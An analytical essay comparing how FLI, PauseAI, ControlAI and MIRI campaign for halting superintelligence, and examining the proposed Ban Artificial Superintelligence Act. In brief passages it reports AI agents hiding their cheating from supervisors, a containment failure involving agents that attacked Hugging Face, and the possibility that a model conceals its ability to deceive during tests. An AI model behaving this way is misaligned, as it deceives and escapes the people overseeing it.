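FLI also advertises to the public under the slogan "Protect What's Human", and it grades the AI companies on safety. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades give reporters an easy story and legislators a reason to doubt voluntary promises, and they may embarrass a company into catching up with its rivals. Grading companies is slightly at odds with FLI's main demand, because a company could earn the top grade while building what FLI wants to prohibit.

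FLI's campaigning has won a great deal of attention, but it is much harder to find a decision that it changed. The companies ignored the 2023 letter, and no government has adopted the 2025 statement.

### PauseAI: marches and amateur lobbyists

PauseAI thinks that most people already want AI to slow down and that politicians neither know enough about the danger nor feel it. It therefore organises people who are already worried. Protests attract press coverage and new members, and the members then write to their representatives and ask to meet them.

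Fournes argues that a small group with a lot to gain, such as the AI industry, will organise itself, while somebody has to organise the public, whose interest in safety is diffuse. Critics objected that the US government had acted against Anthropic's models without any mass movement demanding it. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without one, but replied that the next executive can reverse an overnight decision just as quickly. That is a fair point about sustaining a pause, which might have to last for decades, but it is less persuasive about how to start one.

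The marches have grown. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In February 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does, marched together past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, each bringing roughly the same number of people. PauseAI UK put the total crowd at about 300 and Pull the Plug at about 500. PauseAI UK tries to count peak attendance, which gives a lower figure than counting everyone who turned up at some point, and its organisers say the 300 is very uncertain.

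On 21 November about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills reports that PauseAI called this its largest rally so far.

PauseAI UK had estimated in the spring that its protests were doubling in size about every seven months. Whether November beat that trend depends on which February figure is right:

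From 300 to 1,000 in nine months: log₂(1,000 ÷ 300) ≈ 1.74 doublings, or one every 5.2 months

From 500 to 1,000 in nine months: one doubling in nine months

PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister has to open treaty negotiations. Growing from 1,000 marchers to a million would take ten doublings, or almost six years if each takes seven months. The organisers know this, and their scenario depends on an AI disaster that brings in most of the marchers at once.

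Something like that happened on a small scale in September. After news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings from industry insiders, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, Foot reports. If that means at least 20,000, the November crowd of 1,000 was at most a twentieth of that number. It was still a big step up from the spring, when PauseAI UK had only about 100 volunteers who would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

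Turnout elsewhere has been weaker. In Germany, the headline of Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) was about why so few people who worry about AI join street protests. The article profiled a campaigner who had given up a doctorate in bioinformatics.

PauseAI seems to have had no official part in the largest American protest of the autumn, the "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October, though individual members may well have joined in. The organiser, Irreplaceable, is a non-profit that climate, civil rights and union activists launched in August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the Women's March and a nurses' union, but none of the four campaigns. Irreplaceable organised rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

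#### PauseCon and the lobbying

PauseAI trains its volunteers at conferences called PauseCon. The first, in London in June 2025, drew about 60 people. Another, in Brussels in February 2026, ended with a day of public talks in the European Parliament. In April PauseAI US held one in Washington and arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. Volunteers asked for a treaty with China to halt frontier AI and for public statements about the risk of extinction. They also made a more modest request, for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic senator. Congressional staff are polite to nearly everyone, so it is hard to tell what the meetings achieved.

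In August 2025, more than 60 politicians in Britain signed PauseAI UK's letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro before release. The letter may have helped, but the only evidence is the timing, and the institute was presumably asking for access anyway.

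PauseAI UK also proposed a debate on AI safety that MPs held in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, in December 2025. It sent all MPs a memo and believes three of them used its notes in their speeches. One of the three was Ben Lake. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that he planned to raise the subject again in a Commons debate in October. Lake has also signed ControlAI's statement, so both groups could claim some credit for his support, but people outside his office can't tell how much each deserves. A PauseAI UK film screening in Parliament attracted only two MPs and one peer.

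### The attack on Sam Altman

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act".

Reporters asked PauseAI about its connection to the suspect and whether its warnings had encouraged him. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages had explicitly called for violence. Elmore told Goldman that the suspect had only been on the public server, which the global organisation runs separately from PauseAI US. She added that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging.

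PauseAI forbids breaking the law as well as violence. Elmore expelled two members who wanted to use civil disobedience, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI, which protested at OpenAI's offices. The suspect also visited Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that it told him yes and that he then stopped posting.

Expelling people protects PauseAI's reputation, but it also puts them beyond PauseAI's influence. One of Stop AI's founders allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders by the end of 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

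Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. This objection is plausible, and the campaigns should take it seriously, though no code of conduct can fully answer it. But it applies just as much to the AI companies. *Irreplaceable* quotes a September post in which Evan Hubinger, who runs a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. People who believe this will frighten some listeners by saying it publicly, but voters cannot judge the risk unless they do.

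Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He thinks ignoring peaceful critics feeds resentment and can push a few people to extremes. On that view, a lawful movement gives frightened people a peaceful way to act, though no one can tell from a single attack whether PauseAI prevents more violence than it inspires.

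The nonviolence rule applies to campaigners, not governments. PauseAI and MIRI both accept military intervention, in extreme cases, against a country that breaks a treaty. It is consistent to want only states to use force, but it means "nonviolent" describes the campaign rather than the policy.

### ControlAI: one lawmaker at a time

ControlAI's staff email politicians they have never met, offer a briefing on extinction risk, and ask them to sign the campaign statement. They then encourage the signatories to speak publicly and to support amendments or bills. ControlAI reasons that legislators cannot act on a danger nobody has explained to them, and will be readier to act once they see respectable colleagues take a public position. It says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since November 2024.

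ControlAI also runs a website tool that members of the public can use to write to their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. ControlAI estimates that these emails brought in only 5 to 10 of the signatories, far fewer than the briefings did.

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author published the most detailed assessment of this work. It is not independent, because some of ControlAI's staff helped found the community both evaluators belong to, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose this and invite criticism.

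By 5 May, 125 politicians had reportedly signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would give only about 78 signatures, so a fair number of the 125 presumably signed by email or before their meeting began.

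The two evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to differ in method, size and political setting. Some comparisons tell us little. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and two groups mainly built up networks of sympathetic politicians over 15 and 40 years. The other four are closer. Dividing each total by the length of the campaign, and then by the number of staff working on Parliament, gives:

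| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Per year | Staff on Parliament | Per year for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
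| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The two evaluators conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most resource-efficient they found in recent British history. They stress that it started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject, whereas Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and it got Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

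The table mostly supports them, but ControlAI's lead is less clear than the headline suggests. The Big Ask collected names faster, though with many more staff and for a motion that MPs sign easily. Zero Hour may have done as well as ControlAI per person working on Parliament. The result also depends on whether you count only MPs. All 87 People's Pledge signatories were MPs, while ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or about 35 a year. In the Commons, where governments win or lose their majorities, the People's Pledge gained signatories more than twice as fast as ControlAI.

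The two evaluators rate what ControlAI asks of politicians as a high commitment. That seems generous, because signing the statement does not commit anyone to a ban, whereas Zero Hour's supporters backed a specific bill. ControlAI's nearest equivalent is the September letter to the prime minister about Sobel's bill. According to Stan, the letter had at least 70 signatories, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

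The evaluation also calls more funding for ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Signature counts cannot support this much bigger claim. A government bill came 18 months after the Big Ask's launch and became the Climate Change Act two years later. After 16 months ControlAI had two Lords debates and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered.

ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than the AI industry did. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. The comparison is not like for like, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI mostly targets backbenchers. Access to ministers still matters, though, because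 they decide which bills get parliamentary time.

Parliament's attention has grown faster than the published number of signatories. Ahmed still gave that number as more than 125 at the end of July, which suggests that either growth has been slow since May or the figure was out of date.

#### America, Canada and Germany

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers over the same period, or about 11 a month, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Each British adviser has about 3 meetings a month. Canadian politicians may be easier to reach, or the Canadian total may include shorter conversations, but either way the method seems to work outside Britain. ControlAI also operates in Germany.

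In July, members of both American parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Ahmed mentions it alongside ControlAI's work in the United States but does not credit ControlAI with it. Its name resembles that of the British amendment ControlAI advised on, but that alone is weak evidence that ControlAI influenced the Act.

### MIRI: a book and a draft agreement

MIRI makes the case for a halt to general readers in its book. Its technical reports are for the much smaller number of people who would have to write or check an agreement if a crisis made one possible.

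*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the New York Times bestseller list in its first weeks, which few books about a technical problem do. But the list ranks weekly sales and does not measure how many buyers finished the book or changed their minds. The book's reach probably depends more on the interviews and reviews that came with it.

Sales figures don't measure all of the reports' influence, because other campaigners borrow from them. PauseAI UK, for instance, leaves detailed treaty drafting to groups like MIRI.

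The Sanders–Casar bill may also draw on MIRI's work. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and also systems able "to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". MIRI's draft of November 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The two descriptions are similar enough to suggest that somebody who worked on the bill had read MIRI's draft or a text based on it. The similarity does not show that MIRI persuaded Sanders to want a ban, and the bill omits MIRI's low cap on training and its system of inspections.

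### Attention, endorsements and law

It is easy to mistake one kind of success for another, so here are the results by type:

| Organisation | Attention | Endorsements | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Worldwide coverage of its open letters | Probably over 120,000 signatures for its 2025 statement | No ban passed |
| PauseAI | About 1,000 marchers in November 2026 | Over 60 UK politicians, on a letter about DeepMind and not about a pause | No pause passed |
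| ControlAI | A mailing list of over 200,000 | Over 125 politicians for its statement, over 70 for its bill | An amendment and a bill introduced, neither passed |
| MIRI | A bestselling book | Many prominent readers, but no government | Possibly some wording in an American bill |

None of the four has yet changed the law in the way it wants. According to Ciudad CCS, the House of Commons Library noted in mid-October that Britain still had no law specific to AI. Cappelletti considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

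ControlAI has come closest to success, in the limited sense that legislators have formally proposed text that ControlAI wrote. This is partly because of whom it tries to persuade. A British MP can introduce a bill without the government's support, while MIRI's agreement can't take effect until two presidents accept it. The difference in results therefore does not show that MIRI's staff are worse at persuasion.

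### Did the campaigns cause any of this?

The best evidence that a campaign moved politicians comes from before the July attack on Hugging Face. ControlAI had its 125 signatories by early May, and Sobel and his colleagues had tabled the shutdown amendment in March. Politicians who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic to begin with, and rapid progress in AI must have helped persuade them too. Still, so many politicians probably would not have signed this particular statement if ControlAI had not asked them.

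The July attack probably wasn't necessary for Sobel's bill either. ControlAI had finished its draft in May and advertised on its website for a parliamentarian to introduce it, and Sobel was already working with the group.

The wider surge of support seems to owe more to Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, than to the campaigns. On 8 September, the day Sobel presented the bill, Coxon publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that the movement had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed", and gave Coxon's warning as the reason. Fournes likewise said that events since the resignation had made a pause something politicians could discuss. Their testimony is good evidence because both men run PauseAI and had good reason to credit their own work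 instead.

Ministers also seem to have listened mainly to insiders. A week after Coxon's post, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI, though the campaigners had been giving similar warnings since 2023.

In the United States, Sanders and Casar announced their plan for a ban on 3 September, before Coxon spoke out, so the resignation cannot explain it. The July attack might explain it, since Sanders's office discussed the attack at length. Some AI company employees then endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Bills to ban superintelligence reached the British and American legislatures in the same month, although ControlAI had put far more work into Britain. This suggests a common cause, and the July attack is the obvious candidate, though FLI, MIRI and PauseAI US had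 also been active in America.

The September letter to Burnham may offer a better test of influence on a government. It asked him to support the bill, which he refused to do, and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. By the end of November he was promising to pursue one. The letter may have encouraged him, but after a summer of AI agents breaking into other people's computers, a prime minister about to chair the G20 might well have put AI on the agenda anyway.

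## Where the four have worked together and where they disagree

The four share supporters, money and perhaps some legal wording, which is one reason it is hard to credit any single campaign. They were further apart in March 2023, when FLI asked for a six-month pause in a letter that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign.

### Yudkowsky's reply to the six-month letter

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be "better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter. But he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter was about AI with "human-competitive" intelligence, while he worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people.

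Yudkowsky argued in TIME, and later with Soares, that the first serious attempt at a superintelligence would have to work because nobody would survive a failure. He thought AI researchers were nowhere near ready, because they had no plan and their systems' abilities were improving much faster than their understanding of them. He wrote that the whole field would close the next day if it had to meet even the safety standards for an ordinary road bridge.

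He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large chip clusters, cap the computation used in training, and lower the cap as training methods improved. He thought they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, and that the nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

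Yudkowsky's argument depends on the first serious failure being fatal. The July attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure of containment, but it wasn't fatal, and OpenAI was able to investigate it. He could fairly answer that those agents were much weaker than the systems he had in mind, but in that case nobody knows how many more survivable failures will come before a fatal one.

FLI has since moved most of the way towards Yudkowsky's position on how long a halt should last. It called for six months in its letter, at least 15 years in its 2024 policy, and no fixed term in its 2025 statement. The statement is also about superintelligence, the danger Yudkowsky thought the letter had missed. FLI still differs from him on what to stop in the meantime. It supported a pause on new frontier training in the 2024 policy but did not call for one in the statement. Its main demands also do not include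 air strikes.

MIRI has also softened its position a little. Its 2025 draft agreement would let people keep using existing models and suggests conditions for ending the halt, but it still includes the falling cap and the possibility of military force.

### Shared signatures and money

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, signed FLI's 2025 statement. Mowshowitz reports that Soares would have written it differently but wanted to avoid the narcissism of small differences. Mowshowitz's post about the launch mentions no signatory from PauseAI or ControlAI, but this is weak evidence about whether their leaders signed, since the statement already had 32,214 signatures.

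PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Their logos are among the 42 that the Future of Life Institute displays above the text, but MIRI's is not. MIRI may have had little to say about a document that mostly concerns children, jobs and monopolies.

FLI has also publicised ControlAI. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, an episode of FLI's podcast, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued for banning AI that can outsmart and overpower humans, and compared the AI industry's lobbying with the tobacco industry's. The show notes link to ControlAI's tools for contacting lawmakers and to its job advertisements, which suggests that FLI does not see ControlAI mainly as a competitor for donors and staff.

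FLI has funded at least two of the others. It is PauseAI's largest single funder, and in 2015 it gave MIRI $250,000 for technical research on alignment, long before either organisation campaigned for a halt. The PauseAI funding matters more today because the two groups want different things. FLI's 2025 statement would let current training continue, while PauseAI wants to stop training at roughly the level of 2023. FLI may find it useful to have another group asking for more than it does. But PauseAI is short of money, so falling out with FLI over strategy would hurt it.

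### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September combines a ban like FLI's with a pause like PauseAI's. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a bill to stop the building of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law, and that bill cited FLI's 2023 letter and 2025 statement.

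#### A definition that changed in three weeks

The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions of superintelligence. A system would be illegal if it met either:

- Its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it so that they did.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

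The word "match" extended the ban to AGI, or human-level AI. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, the bill would have banned a product that had just gone on sale. The reference to easy modification widened the ban further, because developers often make a model much more capable by giving it better tools.

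By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, they had narrowed the first definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The definition therefore no longer covers a system that merely equals people. But "most" is still a much easier threshold to meet than the "essentially all" in FLI's statement. The definition's scope also depends heavily on whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field, since today's best models would probably beat an average person at most written tasks.

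The second definition also changed to include the destruction of humanity, which the first summary did not mention. This brought the wording closer to MIRI's draft agreement, and slightly strengthens the case that somebody working on the bill had read the agreement.

#### Systems with warning signs

The Act would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. ControlAI's British bill, published in May, also restricts what it calls precursors, so Sanders and Casar may have borrowed the idea. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but does not link ControlAI to the Sanders-Casar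 Act.

This part is easier to criticize than the definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors' case for the bill does rely on OpenAI's agents, which hid their cheating from the people supervising them. Any good chatbot can also write a convincing lie on request, so if the bill banned every system able to deceive people, it would ban nearly every chatbot.

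The sponsors may intend something milder. Stan describes an AI's ability to modify itself as a warning sign to watch for, and under the first summary, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Asking developers to remove an ability is reasonable if they know how. They mostly don't know how to remove the ability to deceive, and a model that has learned to hide that ability might look the same in tests as one that has lost it.

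#### The pause

The pause would begin immediately and cover advanced AI systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. PauseAI sets the same limit on training, but it deserves little credit for the number because the EU's AI Act already uses it to identify models that might pose a systemic risk.

Of the five invented projects compared earlier, the pause would clearly stop only the large general model, which uses five times the threshold amount of computation. The small model and the protein model are well below the threshold. The company adding 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training to a frontier model would probably have to stop too, because the original model is presumably already over the threshold. The research agents could perhaps continue if they experimented only on small models, but a system that improves its own code might fall under the rule on precursors.

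The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release. This condition is much easier to meet than PauseAI's guarantee of safety, because nobody would have to solve alignment first. It also gives the president a great deal of control over how long the pause lasts. A president could shorten it by quickly appointing officials who favoured weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

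People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Bernie Sanders's Senate office compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Sanders's office has published the full text of the bill, but Congress has not passed it. Reason was still arguing against it as a proposal on 19 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

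### How people responded to the Act

ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. He thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill would make it permanent.

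Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call quoted FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI or MIRI in their reports on the bill's introduction. But their own demands show what each would gain from the Act:

| Organisation | What the Act shares with its demand | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | A ban on superintelligence and approval before release | The ban is permanent, whatever scientists and the public come to think |
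| PauseAI | A pause on the largest training runs | One country pauses first, and safety need not be proved before the pause ends |
| ControlAI | A criminal ban, restrictions on precursors and a duty to seek international agreements | The maximum sentence is 20 years, not life |
| MIRI | A similar definition of superintelligence | Training can continue just below 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap |

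On the text alone, the Act is closest to ControlAI's position. It is awkward for PauseAI, which now says it never asks for a unilateral pause. Casar told reporters that critics, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. PauseAI is now closer to those critics than to Casar on this point.

The Act would direct the government to pursue such an agreement, which Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with the Soviet Union. If MIRI is right that an American pause would gain only about six months, most of the Act's value would depend on how quickly China agreed to halt too.

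### Ban superintelligence, or stop training now?

The campaigns disagree about whether to begin with a demand that many people can accept or with the one they think would be enough.

The case for the first approach is that people can oppose superintelligence without giving up the AI they use or agreeing on a training limit in FLOP. FLI's one-sentence statement won signatures from Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and from the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. They probably would not both sign MIRI's draft agreement. Many politicians are also new to the subject and will need a simple explanation before a debate about training limits. In December 2025, when just over 100 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign, Miotti said that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", according to California Insider.

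The blogger Scott Alexander defended FLI's statement on similar grounds when Dean Ball criticised it for lacking a workable policy. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander argued that people can first show one another that they share a concern and then work out specific plans. Mowshowitz blames the 2023 letter for years of mockery. He also believes it weakened a better statement two months later, in which the Center for AI Safety said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the later statement.

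But the company heads could sign the sentence about extinction because it did not ask them to stop anything, and their companies went on to train much larger models. This is the main reason for wanting a halt to training now. A ban on superintelligence lets companies continue up to a line that nobody has defined, and they will have a strong incentive to say that their next model is legal. Brockman's comment about Astra shows how far they might get before anyone asked whether they had crossed that line, since a company can announce that it may have built AGI without breaking such a ban.

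Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that a small request misleads people about the danger. Asking for a six-month pause suggests that six months might be enough to solve the problem. He thought governments would agree to something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown only if they understood that carrying on as usual would kill their own children.

Soares's signature is the closest thing to a reply from anyone at MIRI. By signing a statement he would have worded differently, he accepted that MIRI could support a broader demand while continuing to publish a stricter one. He had less reason to refuse than Yudkowsky did in 2023, because FLI's statement asks for a ban with no time limit and does not imply that a short pause would be enough. It also does not commit signatories to letting current training continue. PauseAI made a similar choice when it endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also calls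 for a ban on superintelligence but not for a general pause on training.

Supporters of the short demand have still been accused of wanting to stop everything, as Krishnan's "Stop AI" remark showed. A narrow demand may reassure undecided people, but it seems to do little to calm the industry's allies.

President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less useful to the campaigns. According to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. If his supporters adopt the name, they will hear a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban AI.

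There is also some evidence that support for the short demand does not always carry over to a law. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, is another of the organisations whose logos appear on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Someone who distrusts short demands would expect this, because an organisation can endorse a prohibition in a list of 33 principles and then hold back when legislators put one in a bill.

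It is only one organisation, though, and besides a prohibition the Act contained an immediate pause, a new government department and long prison sentences. Its sponsors were two of the best-known progressives in Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the issue before the midterms, which may have made it harder for a group that wants Republican support to endorse his bill. A short bipartisan bill that banned only superintelligence would be a fairer test of FLI's approach. It would still have to define superintelligence, and the Act's sponsors had to change their definition within three weeks.
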